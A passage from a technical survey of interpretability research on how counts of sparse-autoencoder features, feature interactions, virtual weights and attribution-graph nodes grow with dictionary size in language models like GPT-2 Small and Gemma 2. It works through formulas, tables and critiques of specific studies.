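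Whether composed features are a good description depends on the criterion. In *Interpretability as Compression*, Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024) compare two ways of representing a pair of on-off concepts, A and B. One uses a feature for each concept, and the other uses three features that are never active together, for "A only", "B only" and "both". The three-feature version lowers L0 by exactly the probability that A and B occur together. They propose choosing the dictionary that allows the activations to be transmitted in the fewest bits. This criterion sometimes favours the two-feature version.

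Under their formula, which description is shorter depends on how often A and B occur together. Suppose each is present 25 per cent of the time. If they are independent, two features (A and B) need 1.62 bits per input and three (A alone, B alone and both) need 1.73, so the shorter description keeps A and B separate and their interaction remains a pair. If they are present together 20 per cent of the time, two features still need 1.62 bits but three need only 1.29. The shorter description then includes the feature for "both", so the interaction is no longer between two features.

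Ayonrinde and colleagues also consider the extreme case of a GPT-2 dictionary with one feature for every possible text of 128 tokens. Only one feature is ever active, so there are no interactions of any order, but the dictionary is useless as an explanation. By their formula, it needs about 2,000 bits per token (the paper gives 13,993, apparently because it multiplies two terms that its formula adds), while a published dictionary of 25,000 features needs 1,405. A low interaction count therefore doesn't show that a dictionary is good unless one also considers how many features the dictionary has.

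### Treating a family as one feature

If dictionary size changes the count this easily, one remedy is to regroup the children and measure the joint effect of whole families. The mathematics comes from cooperative game theory, which studies what groups of players achieve together. *An interaction index for multichoice games* (Ridaoui, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2018) restates a construction by Grabisch and Roubens that treats a whole group as a single player, so either all its members take part or none do.

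Let v(S) be the output with only the features in the set S kept, as in the test for non-additive interactions. One can write it as a sum of coefficients t, one for every set of features contained in S:

v(S) = sum of t(T) over all sets T within S

The coefficient of a set is the part of its effect that its smaller subsets do not explain. *Distributing Synergy Functions* (2023) shows that for two features, t(A) is v(A) − v(none), and t(A,B) is the same interaction as in the toy network of negation and praise. The Möbius transform computes these coefficients. For their sixteen features, Ma and colleagues fit a model with only 137 coefficients, for the constant, the single features and the pairs.

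Now let A and B be two families with no member in common. Their joint effect beyond their separate effects is

J(A,B) = v(A and B) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

The first term contains the coefficients of all sets drawn from the two families together. Subtracting v(A) and v(B) removes every set that lies entirely within one family. This removes the empty set twice, and the last term puts it back once. Therefore

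J(A,B) = sum of t(S) over all sets S within A and B that contain at least one member of each

When each family has a single member and some background features stay in place, the sum runs over every set that contains both members and any part of that background. *GRALIS* (2026) gives the formula for this ungrouped case. The version for families follows from the same cancellation.

Two families of two children have nine sets that touch both: four pairs, four triples and one set of all four. With three children each there are 49, of which only nine are pairs. Suppose A has children a₁ and a₂, B has children b₁ and b₂, and the coefficients that are not zero are these:

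| Set | Coefficient |
|---|---|
| a₁, b₁ | 3 |
| a₁, b₂ | 1 |
| a₂, b₂ | 2 |
| a₁, a₂, b₁ | 4 |

The joint effect of the families is 3 + 1 + 2 + 4 = 10. In the small dictionary this looks like an ordinary pair with a strength of 10, but in the large dictionary the largest part, 4, comes from a triple. A researcher who searched the large dictionary only for pairs would find coefficients adding up to 6 and might conclude that the other 4 had disappeared.

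The measured interaction between two features can include part of the interaction among a larger set that contains them. Ma and colleagues average over random backgrounds in which every other feature is present half the time, so a triple adds half its coefficient to each of its three pairs, and a set of four adds a quarter of its coefficient to each of its six. The triple above, with a coefficient of 4, would add 2 to the measured interactions of a₁ with a₂, a₁ with b₁, and a₂ with b₁. A pair may therefore pass a threshold even if its own coefficient is zero.

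Strong interactions can also cancel. If a₁ and b₁ have a coefficient of +5, a₂ and b₂ have −5, and all others are zero, the families have no joint effect. The large dictionary would then have two strong interactions where the small one has none. So the absence of a coarse interaction means only that the finer ones add up to zero, not that there are none.

Interactions among siblings become part of the parent's own effect and do not enter J. In another example from Zheng and colleagues, "This movie is boring and disappointing", either negative word can be enough to make the sentence negative. If each word lowers a sentiment score by 2, and both together also lower it by only 2, their interaction is +2, which corrects for counting the same criticism twice. If a broader feature for criticism replaces the two words, its effect is −2 and no interaction remains.

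Zheng and colleagues propose a different score for groups. They divide each interaction's effect equally among its members and credit a group only with interactions that include all of it. Under this rule, an interaction with "cats" but not "dogs" contributes nothing to the group "cats and dogs", though it contributes to the score of "cats" alone. They show that such partly overlapping interactions are why a group's score can differ from the sum of its members' scores. Their rule suits parts that work only together, such as "rain" and "-ing", but not children that result from splitting, since any one of them can play the parent's role alone. For such families, J is the better measure because it includes every set with at least one member from each side.

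### When siblings never fire together

Switching on a whole family at once makes sense if its children can all be active on the same token. After clean splitting they never are, so J describes a state that no text produces. Suppose A and B have three children each, and each pair of one child from A and one from B has a joint effect of 10. If there are no higher-order coefficients, J adds up the nine pairs to get 90. On an actual token where both families are active, only one child of each is active, so the joint effect is 10, the same as for the parents.

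For siblings that never fire together, the sum has to be replaced with an average:

joint effect of the parents = sum of p(i,j) · t(aᵢ,bⱼ)

Here p(i,j) is the share of the parents' common tokens on which aᵢ and bⱼ are the active children. If all nine combinations are equally common, each contributes one ninth of 10, or about 1.1, which is the source of the numbers in the threshold example. The formula also assumes a child has the same activation and direction the parent would have had on that token. If the larger dictionary reconstructs the activation more accurately, small differences will remain.

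This formula excludes interactions between siblings and triples containing two siblings, because siblings are never active together. Splitting turns each pair of parents into k² pairs of children, only one of which is active at a time. It is therefore important to state whether a count covers a single token or the whole corpus. For the same split, a list compiled over the corpus can contain all k² pairs, which gives an exponent of 2, while exactly one pair is active on any token where the parents interact, which gives an exponent of 0.

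The number of interactions found also depends on the choice of intervention. Ma and colleagues select features that are already active on a prompt, so they never test siblings that exclude each other. Researchers who switch features on artificially can combine such siblings, and may then find interactions that play no part in the network's normal behaviour.

Siblings in trained dictionaries sometimes fire on the same token. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom measured how often features fire together in dictionaries of different sizes for GPT-2 Small and Gemma 2 2B, and found that the rate per pair fell steadily as the dictionaries grew. Much of this drop is unavoidable when L0 hardly changes. With 35 of 768 features active, about one possible pair in 500 is active on a token, and with 44 of 98,304 active, about one in five million is. More informatively, they found that some features fire together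 more often than they would if they were independent, and that these cases become less common in larger dictionaries but do not disappear.

One of their examples from Gemma 2 2B involves a feature for "some of" and another for "all of". Both are active on "many of", and their relative strength shifts as the text moves from "many of" towards "almost all of". If both features split from one broader quantity feature, then two siblings are active at once. Their interaction with each other, and any triple they form with another feature, then has to go back into the calculation.

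Geometry may be one reason for such overlaps. In a standard SAE with ReLU, a feature is active on one side of a flat boundary in activation space. Zhang and colleagues prove that a single such feature can pick out a group of inputs exactly only if a flat boundary separates that group from all the others. A narrow concept that lies in the middle of its siblings has no such boundary, so its feature must either miss some of the concept's examples or fire on some of its siblings' examples. SAEs that keep only the k largest activations are less restricted, because a feature's active region can consist of several separate pieces.

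## How do feature and pair counts grow in trained language models?

Researchers have trained dictionaries of many sizes on the same network, but none appears to have published counts of non-additive interactions at several sizes. Growth exponents for trained models therefore come from simpler counts, such as the number of features that fire or the number of pairs active on one token. Most of the evidence comes from two series of dictionaries, one for GPT-2 Small and one for Gemma 2 2B.

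### Eight dictionaries for GPT-2 Small

Leask and colleagues trained all eight of their GPT-2 dictionaries on 300 million tokens with the same sparsity penalty. The table gives their reported L0 and mean squared reconstruction error, along with pair counts calculated as m(m − 1)/2 and L0(L0 − 1)/2.

| Dictionary size | Error | L0 | Possible pairs | Pairs active on a token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 2.72 | 35.2 | 294,528 | 602 |
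| 1,536 | 2.22 | 39.5 | 1.18 million | 760 |
| 3,072 | 1.89 | 42.4 | 4.72 million | 878 |
| 6,144 | 1.63 | 43.8 | 18.9 million | 937 |
| 12,288 | 1.46 | 43.9 | 75.5 million | 942 |
| 24,576 | 1.33 | 42.9 | 302 million | 899 |
| 49,152 | 1.21 | 42.4 | 1.21 billion | 878 |
| 98,304 | 1.14 | 43.9 | 4.83 billion | 942 |

The dictionary grows 128-fold from the first row to the last. Over that range, possible pairs grow with an exponent of 2.00, as the formula requires, while pairs active on a token grow with an exponent of 0.09. The exponent for active pairs is 0.21 up to 6,144 features and 0.00 from there to 98,304.

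The last column is somewhat too low, because it applies the formula to an average. If n is the number of features active on a token, the average number of active pairs is

(L0² − L0 + variance of n)/2

If n had a standard deviation of 15 in every dictionary, each count would be about 112 higher and the exponent would be 0.08. The exponent would be noticeably larger only if n varied much more from token to token in the larger dictionaries.

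The sparsity penalty helps to keep L0 this flat, because activating an extra feature is worthwhile only if it reduces the error by more than it increases the penalty. In a post about the same dictionaries, Bussmann and Leask show that L0 can rise much more when the penalty has less influence. They added only the novel features of the larger dictionaries to the 768-feature one and then retrained the decoder. One of these "Frankenstein" dictionaries has 10,485 features and averages 109.7 active features per token, compared with about 44 for the ordinary dictionary of 12,288.

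That makes about 5,960 active pairs per token, compared with 942 for the ordinary dictionary. The exponent from 768 features is 0.88, compared with 0.16 for ordinary training up to 12,288 features. Both dictionaries describe the same layer of the same network, so the near-constant number of active pairs under ordinary training is weak evidence that the network itself combines only a few hundred pairs of things at a time.

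L0 can also fall as a dictionary grows. Bussmann and Leask list two dictionaries for layer 3 of another language model, Pythia-410M. L0 is 51.0 with 8,192 features and 43.2 with 16,384, so active pairs drop from 1,275 to 912, an exponent of −0.48.

### From 16,384 features to a million

A count of active pairs includes features that fire without affecting what the model does. In the preprint *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations*, Sarkar and Deka (2026) tried to separate these from the features that do affect it. They studied layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B with seven dictionaries of 16,384 to 1,048,576 features, chosen to have similar L0. The dictionaries come from *Gemma Scope* (2024), a public collection for Google's Gemma 2 models.

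The direct way to measure a feature's effect is to change its activation, run the rest of the model again and compare the outputs. With a million features this takes too much computation, so Sarkar and Deka used attribution patching, which estimates the effects of all the features together from two forward passes and one backward pass. The score of feature i is

average over text of |fᵢ(x) · ∂L/∂fᵢ|

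Here L measures how much the model's predicted probabilities differ between an unaltered run and an altered one, and ∂L/∂fᵢ is the rate at which L changes with the feature's activation. Multiplying the activation by this rate would give the exact effect of removing the feature if L changed linearly with the activation.

Features in the model often don't respond linearly, as the method assumes they do. In the toy network of negation and praise, the unfavourable feature D has an activation of 0.3 on "not a good film" and rises by 0.8 per unit of negation. The method would estimate that removing negation lowers D by 0.8, but D can only fall by 0.3 before it reaches zero.

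Sarkar and Deka compared the estimates with exact patching for 1,000 random features and found a rank correlation of 0.84, rising above 0.95 among the top 5 per cent. The estimates agree much less well with the effect of setting a feature to zero (0.36) or to its average (0.19). This is a serious weakness in using them as a guide to interactions, because tests such as that of Ma and colleagues remove features.

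A feature counts as causal if its score exceeds a fixed threshold. Sarkar and Deka set the threshold so that the top 2 per cent of features in the smallest dictionary pass, and used that same threshold, about 3.6 × 10⁻⁶, for all the larger ones. They therefore chose the starting count of 328 (0.02 × 16,384) and measured only the change from it. They also counted the features that fire on more than one token in 10,000.

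| Count | 16,384 features | 1,048,576 features | Growth | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Possible pairs | 134 million | 550 billion | 4,096× | 2.00 |
| Features that fire | 15,973 | 249,566 | 15.6× | 0.66 |
| Possible pairs of these | 128 million | 31 billion | 244× | 1.32 |
| Features above the threshold | 328 | 1,427 | 4.35× | 0.35 |
| Possible pairs of these | 53,628 | 1.02 million | 19× | 0.71 |

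Sarkar and Deka measured the two feature counts, and the pair counts and exponents are calculated from them. The last row has about a million pairs, compared with 550 billion in the first, but a pair in the last row isn't necessarily an interaction, because two features can each have a large effect without interacting. If a constant share of the pairs in the last row interact, the number of interactions grows with an exponent of 0.71. If each feature above the threshold interacts with a constant number of others, the exponent is 0.35. Interactions that involve a feature below the threshold could grow at a different rate.

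The count of features that fire depends heavily on the cutoff of one token in 10,000. The firing frequencies of all the features in a dictionary add up to L0, so at most 10,000 × L0 features can exceed the cutoff. With an L0 of 50, the limit is 500,000 features for a dictionary of any size. A feature can therefore drop out of the count just by firing less often. *Gemma Scope* reports that most features for Gemma 2 9B fire less often as dictionaries trained with the same penalty grow from 16,384 to 524,288 features.

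In two other size series, the number of firing features also grows more slowly than the dictionary. *ELROND* (2026) trained dictionaries on gradients from an image-generating diffusion model, with exactly 32 active features per input. As the dictionary grew from 2,048 to 65,536 features, the number active on at least one input rose from 1,497 to 9,228, an exponent of 0.52. Each input had 496 active pairs at every dictionary size, because 32 features form 496 pairs.

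*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders with up to a million features. In one of its two training set-ups, fewer than 300,000 of the million features fired on a sample of about 200,000 tokens, possibly because of how the larger models were initialised. The number of features that closely match a single neuron levelled off near 20,480, twice the number of neurons, so the growth exponent for these features was close to zero once the transcoder was large enough.

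### The dip at 65,536 features

An exponent calculated from two endpoints hides what happens between them. These are Sarkar and Deka's counts at all seven sizes, with an exponent for each doubling:

| Dictionary size | Features above the threshold | Exponent since the previous size |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 328 | |
| 32,768 | 240 | −0.45 |
| 65,536 | 171 | −0.49 |
| 131,072 | 532 | 1.64 |
| 262,144 | 488 | −0.12 |
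| 524,288 | 763 | 0.64 |
| 1,048,576 | 1,427 | 0.90 |

None of the six doublings has an exponent near 0.35. The count nearly halves over the first two doublings, triples at the third and almost doubles at the last. The exponent would be 0.77 if the series started at 65,536 features instead of 16,384.

Sarkar and Deka attribute the dip to splitting. In their account, medium-sized dictionaries divide one influential direction between two features, each scoring below the threshold, and larger dictionaries have features that recombine the parts. They planned to test this by comparing the features' directions, but they had not saved the decoder matrices, so they compared scores instead. They say a definitive test has yet to be done.

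Splitting under a fixed threshold could well explain the fall, since each child's average score is a share of its parent's. The recovery is harder to explain, since further splitting should reduce the scores again. Novel features could account for some of it. The dictionary with 65,536 features may also differ from its neighbours by chance, since the sweep has only one dictionary of each size.

The published interval does not account for that possibility. Sarkar and Deka give a 95 per cent interval of 3.86 to 4.91 for the overall growth of 4.35 times, which corresponds to exponents from 0.32 to 0.38. They obtained it by resampling the features within each dictionary. Treating 328 and 1,427 as ordinary random counts gives practically the same interval, so it reflects only counting noise. Using other prompts, or another training run at each size, could change the result much more.

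### How much the threshold and L0 matter

Sarkar and Deka repeated the count with thresholds from a tenth to ten times the original.

| Threshold, relative to the original | Growth from 16,384 to 1,048,576 | Exponent |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 21.4× | 0.74 |
| 0.3 | 12.3× | 0.60 |
| 1 | 4.35× | 0.35 |
| 3 | 3.10× | 0.27 |
| 10 | 4.43× | 0.36 |

Sarkar and Deka had set a criterion in advance: growth below tenfold for at least four of the five thresholds. Only three passed, and they report the test as failed. At the loosest threshold, the number of causal features grows faster than the number of features that fire (21.4 times against 15.6), which reverses the paper's main finding. Sarkar and Deka respond that signal can no longer be separated from noise at the two loosest thresholds. This may be right, but they offer no independent way to tell where the noise begins.

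An appendix to the same paper reports a similar check, in which growth stays between 4.0 and 4.7 times for thresholds from a quarter of the original to four times the original. This is hard to reconcile with the growth of 12.3 times when the threshold is 0.3 of the original, since 0.3 is close to a quarter.

L0 has an even larger effect. When Sarkar and Deka used the collection's default dictionaries, in which more features fire per token at the larger sizes, the count above the original threshold rose from 328 to 28,801. This gives an exponent of about 1.08 over a 64-fold range of dictionary sizes, three times the value with matched L0. Possible pairs of these features would grow with an exponent of 2.15, faster than possible pairs in the whole dictionary. Sarkar and Deka treat these figures as an artefact of L0 and the matched ones as the real measurement. Matching L0 makes the comparison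 cleaner, but the network does not determine which L0 is right, and the default dictionaries give twenty times as many causal features in the same layer.

A further control supports the same conclusion. A random encoder replaced the trained encoder of the 16,384-feature dictionary, while everything else, including the threshold, stayed the same. Almost every feature then fired, and 3,040 passed the test, up from 328. The count therefore partly measures how selective the encoder is. The count also grew more slowly with other SAE designs than in the main sweep. Over a 16-fold range of dictionary sizes, it rose by a factor of 1.32 to 1.56, depending on the design, which corresponds to exponents between 0.10 and 0.16.

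All these counts come from 200 prompts of at most 512 tokens and consider effects only at the last token of each prompt. A feature that matters only for rare topics, or in the middle of a text, could easily look inactive. The features that pass also may not correspond to the network's own causal directions. Sarkar and Deka built an artificial model with 50 known causal directions and trained 24 SAEs on it. None of the SAEs recovered any of the 50, even when a cosine similarity of just 0.3 counted as a match.

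The paper counts exactly 328 causal features in both Gemma 2 2B and the larger Gemma 2 9B at the same dictionary size because it sets a separate threshold for each model, at the top 2 per cent of that model's scores. The authors acknowledge that this forces the counts to match. A better comparison applies the larger model's threshold to the smaller model's scores, and 336 features pass. This suggests that the two sets of scores have similar distributions, but the comparison covers only one dictionary size, so it doesn't show how the count grows in the larger model.

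### Direct measurements of pairs

Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom came closest to counting pairs across dictionary sizes. They used seven of the eight GPT-2 dictionaries, up to 49,152 features, and recorded which features fired together in a sample of about two million tokens. To reduce noise, they ignored activations below 1.5. Even with this cutoff, the number of active features per token still levelled off as dictionaries grew. It settled near 30, which makes about 435 pairs, roughly half as many as in the larger dictionaries of the first table.

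They report how often pairs fire together and how the pairs group into clusters, but not how many different pairs occur. That total would be hard to interpret at this sample size. Two million tokens with 435 pairs each give about 890 million joint firings, fewer than the 1.2 billion possible pairs in the largest dictionary they used. Even if no pair occurred twice, a quarter of the possible pairs would be missing. In the dictionary of 768 features, the same sample could cover every possible pair many times over.

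The clusters do not give an exponent either. Clarke and colleagues scored each pair by the number of tokens on which both features fire, divided by the number on which at least one does. They then searched for a cutoff that kept the largest connected cluster at no more than 200 features. As dictionaries grow, the average cluster shrinks, and the share of features that belong to any cluster falls before levelling off. But because the cutoff changes from one dictionary to the next, the same pair could count as linked at one size and not at another, even if its features fire together just as often.

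A different approach is to add up the strengths of the pairs. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, define the effective interference of two features as

(dᵢ · dⱼ) × average of fᵢ(x)·fⱼ(x)

The first factor is the overlap of the two directions, and the second is large when the features fire together often or strongly. On average, each pair changes the squared length of the reconstructed activation vector by twice this product. The measure describes only the reconstruction, not what later layers do.

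Costa and Tolooshams vary the dictionary size for Pythia-160M, but they track the total strength, not the number of pairs. The number of pairs can grow without changing the total strength. If one feature of a pair splits into two children that keep its direction and fire on separate tokens, the pair becomes two pairs whose interferences add up to the original.

Any count of co-active pairs in a very large dictionary will probably miss some. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) tested how reliably features fire on new texts similar to those that activate them. In dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, average reliability was 0.92 to 0.94 with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million. If misses are independent, two features that should both fire on a text would do so about 86 per cent of the time in the smaller dictionaries and about 74 per cent in the larger ones. This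 drop would lower the growth exponent of joint firings by about 0.06, too little to explain the flat counts.

A researcher can also limit the number of pairs by design. *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained one SAE on the input of an MLP sublayer and another on its output, with an extra penalty that favours a small number of strong connections between the two sets of features. Exactly 32 features are active on each side, so at most 32 × 32 = 1,024 connections can be non-zero on a token. This limit is the same at every dictionary size, although about 1.07 billion connections are possible with 32,768 features per dictionary.

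## How many connections do the weights and single prompts show?

Connections are easier to count than non-additive interactions because researchers can calculate connection strengths from the weights without running the network. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* contains the fullest calculation of this kind, expanding a one-layer transformer with 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million virtual weights. Many of those virtual weights have very little effect, and the number left after removing them depends on the rule for deciding which ones matter.

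### Where 331 million weights come from

The transformer has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens and takes up to 1,024 tokens at a time. That gives 5,120 inputs, one for each vocabulary token and one for each position. It has four attention heads, which move information between tokens, and one MLP sublayer, which Turner and colleagues replace with a transcoder of 4,096 features and an error term. The virtual weights then fall into six families, and the shapes of the matrices determine how many weights each family has.

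| Connection | Shape | Weights when m = 4,096 |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs to predicted tokens, directly | 5,120 × 4,096 | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to predicted tokens, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × 4,096 | 83,886,080 |
| Pairs of inputs that set the attention pattern | 4 × 5,120 × 5,120 | 104,857,600 |
| Inputs to features, directly | 5,120 × m | 20,971,520 |
| Inputs to features, through attention | 4 × 5,120 × m | 83,886,080 |
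| Features to predicted tokens | m × 4,096 | 16,777,216 |

These add up to 331,350,016, exactly the total in the paper. The first three families don't involve the transcoder and contain 209,715,200 weights. Each transcoder feature adds 5,120 + 20,480 + 4,096 = 29,696 more, so

number of virtual weights = 209,715,200 + 29,696·m

Doubling the dictionary to 8,192 features would therefore add about 122 million weights to an unchanged network, an increase of 37 per cent, or a growth exponent of 0.45. The exponent approaches 1 as the dictionary grows and the fixed part makes up a smaller share of the total. With a million features, the total would be about 30 billion weights, nearly all of them due to the dictionary. Turner and colleagues used only one dictionary size, so the formula gives the total at other sizes but not how many of the added weights would matter.

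The growth is linear because each of these weights involves at most one learned feature. The other end is a token or a position, and the number of those stays fixed as the dictionary grows. In a two-layer network with a transcoder of m features in each layer, every first-layer feature would also connect to every second-layer feature, once directly and once through each of the four heads. That makes 5m² connections, or 84 million with 4,096 features per layer and 336 million with 8,192. The second layer's attention would add 4m² weights for pairs of first-layer features.

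The number of feature pairs grows with the square of the number of features, so testing every weight is impractical for large models. Olah and colleagues write that they train cross-layer transcoders with tens of millions of features and may eventually need billions. Ten million features form about 50 trillion pairs, and a billion form about 500 quadrillion.

Almost none of these weights would be exactly zero. In the one-layer transformer, the features read from and write to a vector of 256 numbers, and at most 256 directions in that space can all be perpendicular. Two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of about 0.06 (1/√256), positive or negative. Nearly every feature therefore has at least a weak connection to nearly everything that reads from the same vector, whether or not the network uses it, so the number of non-zero weights would roughly equal the number of possible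 pairs.

### Weights that affect the output and weights that improve it

Turner and colleagues measure two properties of each weight. Its effectiveness estimates how much the network's predicted probabilities would change without it. For a weight w that leads from a source with activation s to a possible next token j, the formula is

effectiveness = ½·w²·(average of s²·pⱼ·(1 − pⱼ))

where pⱼ is the probability that the network gives to token j. The last two factors make the result small when the token is almost certain or almost ruled out, because a small push then changes the probabilities very little. A large weight can therefore have almost no effect. The weight from "IN" to "utions" is the largest from that token, but its effectiveness is about a thousand times lower than that of the most effective ones, since other parts of the network make "utions" very unlikely. Sorting by effectiveness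 instead puts "T" and "E" at the top, both plausible continuations of a capitalised word.

Helpfulness is the average increase in the training loss when a weight is removed. It is positive for a weight that improves the predictions and negative for one that makes them worse. Estimating it takes far more computation, because a typical weight helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so its average effect is close to zero. The researchers therefore estimated it for only a random sample of 7,765 weights, using a billion tokens of text.

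They also removed weights, starting with the least effective, and measured the loss on new text. Removing 70 per cent raised the loss by about 0.01 nats (the unit of loss with natural logarithms), and removing 85 per cent raised it by 0.07. For comparison, guessing all tokens with equal probability gives a loss of 8.32 and the trained network has a loss of 3.38, so all the weights together lower the loss by about 4.94 nats. Removing 99 per cent, which leaves roughly as many weights as the original network has parameters, seriously damaged performance.

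In the sample, 47.6 per cent of weights helped on average and about 13 per cent had no effect. Among those with any effect, only about 55 per cent helped. Half of the measured effects would be positive even if they were pure noise, so the 47.6 per cent figure doesn't show that nearly half of the weights are useful. When the researchers counted only the weights that helped with statistical confidence, tens of per cent still remained. But 2.43 per cent of the weights account for 90 per cent of the total help.

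| Weights kept | Share | Number |
|---|---|---|
| Effectiveness above zero | 95.2% | 315 million |
| Helpful on average | 47.6% | 158 million |
| Enough to keep the added loss near 0.01 nats | 30% | 99 million |
| Enough to keep the added loss near 0.07 nats | 15% | 50 million |
| The most helpful, with 99% of the total help | 13.6% | 45 million |
| The most helpful, with 90% of the total help | 2.43% | 8 million |

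The shares that involve helpfulness are estimated from the sample, and the numbers scale them up to all 331 million weights. The 8 million in the last row is a rough figure because it is based on only about 190 sampled weights. It also depends on the assumption that weights contribute independently, although removing many at once could have a different effect from removing them one at a time. Even so, 8 million is nearly three times the number of parameters in the original network. Turner and colleagues suspect that the high count comes from their choice of tokens and features as units, and that the same network might need far fewer weights if it were described in different units.

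One of their examples shows how a list of strong weights can mislead even when every weight is real. A transcoder feature fires on line breaks in computer code, and its largest positive direct weights come from positions in the text. Position also reaches the feature through attention, and the two contributions nearly cancel at every position, leaving a roughly constant offset. A count of the position weights from both routes would include many strong connections that together do almost nothing. The weights that matter most are negative ones from other kinds of white space, which stop the feature from firing on those tokens. For a feature that fires on Chinese text, however, the largest weights are helpful and point to Chinese punctuation and pieces of Chinese characters.

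### What a larger dictionary would do to these measures

Nobody has repeated the study with a larger transcoder, but we can work out the effect of clean splitting from the definitions. Suppose a feature splits into four equally common children that fire on separate tokens, with the same direction and activations as the parent. The parent has one weight to each of the 4,096 possible next tokens, so the children have 16,384 in total. Effectiveness is an average over all text, so each child's weight is a quarter as effective as the parent's. A fixed threshold could therefore remove all four weights that replace a parent weight, while a rule that keeps 90 per cent of the total effectiveness would keep about four times as many weights as before.

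Helpfulness adds up in the same way, but splitting can separate helpful effects from harmful ones. If a parent's weight lowers the loss by 3 units in one context and raises it by 2 in another, its helpfulness is 1. If the parent splits into one child for each context, one child's weight has a helpfulness of 3 and the other's has a helpfulness of −2. The total for helpful weights rises from 1 to 3, and a harmful weight appears, even though the network hasn't changed.

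For larger models, Ameisen and colleagues use simpler measures that combine a weight with how often its two features are active together. In an 18-layer research model, they compared the weights of 1,000 features with the features' activity on about 150 million tokens of text. Many weights, including a sizeable share of the largest positive ones (beyond the 99.9999th percentile), joined features that were never active together. Some of these pairs may be active together in other text. A strong negative weight may also be why two features are never active together, so the connection between them can still be important.

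Their first measure, expected residual attribution, multiplies the virtual weight by the average activation of the source, counting only tokens on which the target is active. The second, target-weighted expected residual attribution or TWERA, is

TWERA = V·(average of aₛ·aₜ)/(average of aₜ)

where V is the virtual weight and aₛ and aₜ are the activations of the source and target. The choice of measure affects how fast a count grows. In the earlier threshold example, an effect of 10 spreads evenly over nine pairs of children. The first measure would likewise give each of nine connections a strength of about 1.1, below the threshold of 2. TWERA also divides by the target's average activation, which splitting reduces to a third, so each connection keeps a strength of about 3.3 and all nine pass.

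TWERA removes many puzzling connections. But it handles suppression badly, and it gives high values to some feature pairs with extremely small virtual weights because their joint activity is high.

### Setting the number of connections in advance

Researchers can also limit the number of connections during training. Turner and colleagues mention sparsely connected cross-layer transcoders, which mask virtual weights so that each feature depends on only a few earlier ones. The mask is a table of zeros and ones that multiply the weights, and a zero removes a connection on every text. A penalty on the number of ones controls how many connections remain, much as the sparsity penalty controls L0.

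If each feature keeps 100 incoming connections on average, a dictionary of m features has 100m connections. The growth exponent is then 1 because of the training setting, so it is not evidence about the network. The accuracy a dictionary reaches under a given limit would be more informative. Suppose a small dictionary has a feature for animals, and a large one has separate features for horses, frogs and owls. A later feature that needed one connection from "animals" may now need one from each of the three. If the limit stays at 100, it loses other connections, and the reconstruction gets worse.

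A short list of connections can also be wrong. One research group trained transformers with most of their weights held at zero, which produces small circuits that people can read. Turner and colleagues report that when Drori repeated this work, some circuits were not faithful to what the model computes.

### From a prompt to a graph

The size of a single-prompt graph, or attribution graph, depends mainly on prompt length and L0. Each active feature has a separate node for every token on which it fires. There are also nodes for the prompt tokens, the possible outputs, and the transcoder's error at each layer and token. The edges include effects that attention carries from one token to another.

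The largest dictionary that Ameisen and colleagues trained for the 18-layer model has 10 million features and an L0 of 88. A prompt of 20 tokens therefore produces about 1,760 feature nodes, which form about 1.5 million pairs. Not all of these pairs can be edges, because a feature can only influence features in later layers, at the same token or later ones. Doubling the dictionary size at the same L0 would not change the number of possible edges, but doubling the prompt length would increase it about fourfold.

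A graph of that size is too large to read, so Ameisen and colleagues prune it. They first replace every edge with its absolute value and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. In the toy network of negation and praise, the unfavourable feature receives 0.8 from negation and 0.4 from praise on "not a good film", so the scaled values are two thirds and one third. If P is the matrix of scaled values, the total influence of one node on another along paths of any length is

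P + P² + P³ + … = (I − P)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. The researchers rank nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top ones until they account for about 80 per cent of it. They then prune the edges between the remaining nodes in the same way, keeping about 98 per cent of the influence. The absolute values have a side effect. Two strong inputs that cancel each other, like the position inputs to the line-break feature, both rank as influential.

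Pruning typically removes about nine tenths of the nodes and leaves one edge in 500. Ameisen and colleagues chose the cutoffs by hand and call the choice arbitrary. They show the results of four cutoffs for one prompt. The completeness score in the table is the share of the nodes' input that comes from features and tokens rather than errors or pruned nodes, with influential nodes counting for more.

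| Share of influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

From the last row to the first, the number of nodes grows almost ninefold and the number of possible pairs grows 79-fold, from 351 to 27,730. All four rows use the same model, prompt and dictionary.

Because the cutoff is a share of total influence, splitting also changes the node count differently than it would under a fixed threshold. Suppose 100 nodes have equal influence, and each is replaced by two nodes that fire together, each with half the original influence. The 80 per cent rule then keeps 160 nodes instead of 80, while a fixed threshold might keep none. If the features split cleanly, so that only one child of each is active on a given token, the rule still keeps 80.

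### Grouping nodes by hand

Even pruned graphs contain many features that seem to play the same role. For example, when the model completes an acronym for "The National Digital Analytics Group", three features fire on "Digital". They respond to the word in different cases and contexts, but the acronym depends only on its first letter. All three have positive edges to the same later nodes. Ameisen and colleagues merge such features into a "supernode".

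The edge between two supernodes is the average, over the target features, of the total input each one receives from the source group. Features that get more of their input from outside their own group count for more in the average. If one group has six features and the other has four, up to 24 edges become one.

The researchers choose the groups by hand, with the particular prompt in mind. For a prompt about which sport Michael Jordan plays, one supernode combines features for the name "Michael", for Jordan himself and for other celebrities. It also contains features with several unrelated meanings, such as one that fires more strongly on "synergy" than on "Michael Jordan". A supernode is therefore different from a parent in a smaller dictionary, which would group the same features on every prompt. Ameisen and colleagues tried automatic clustering, but no method produced all the groups they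 needed. They add that grouping by hand probably loses information and makes it hard to tell whether a mechanism works the same way on other prompts. (Automatic methods for merging families have to solve the same problem without a person to choose the groups.)

### Graphs from larger dictionaries

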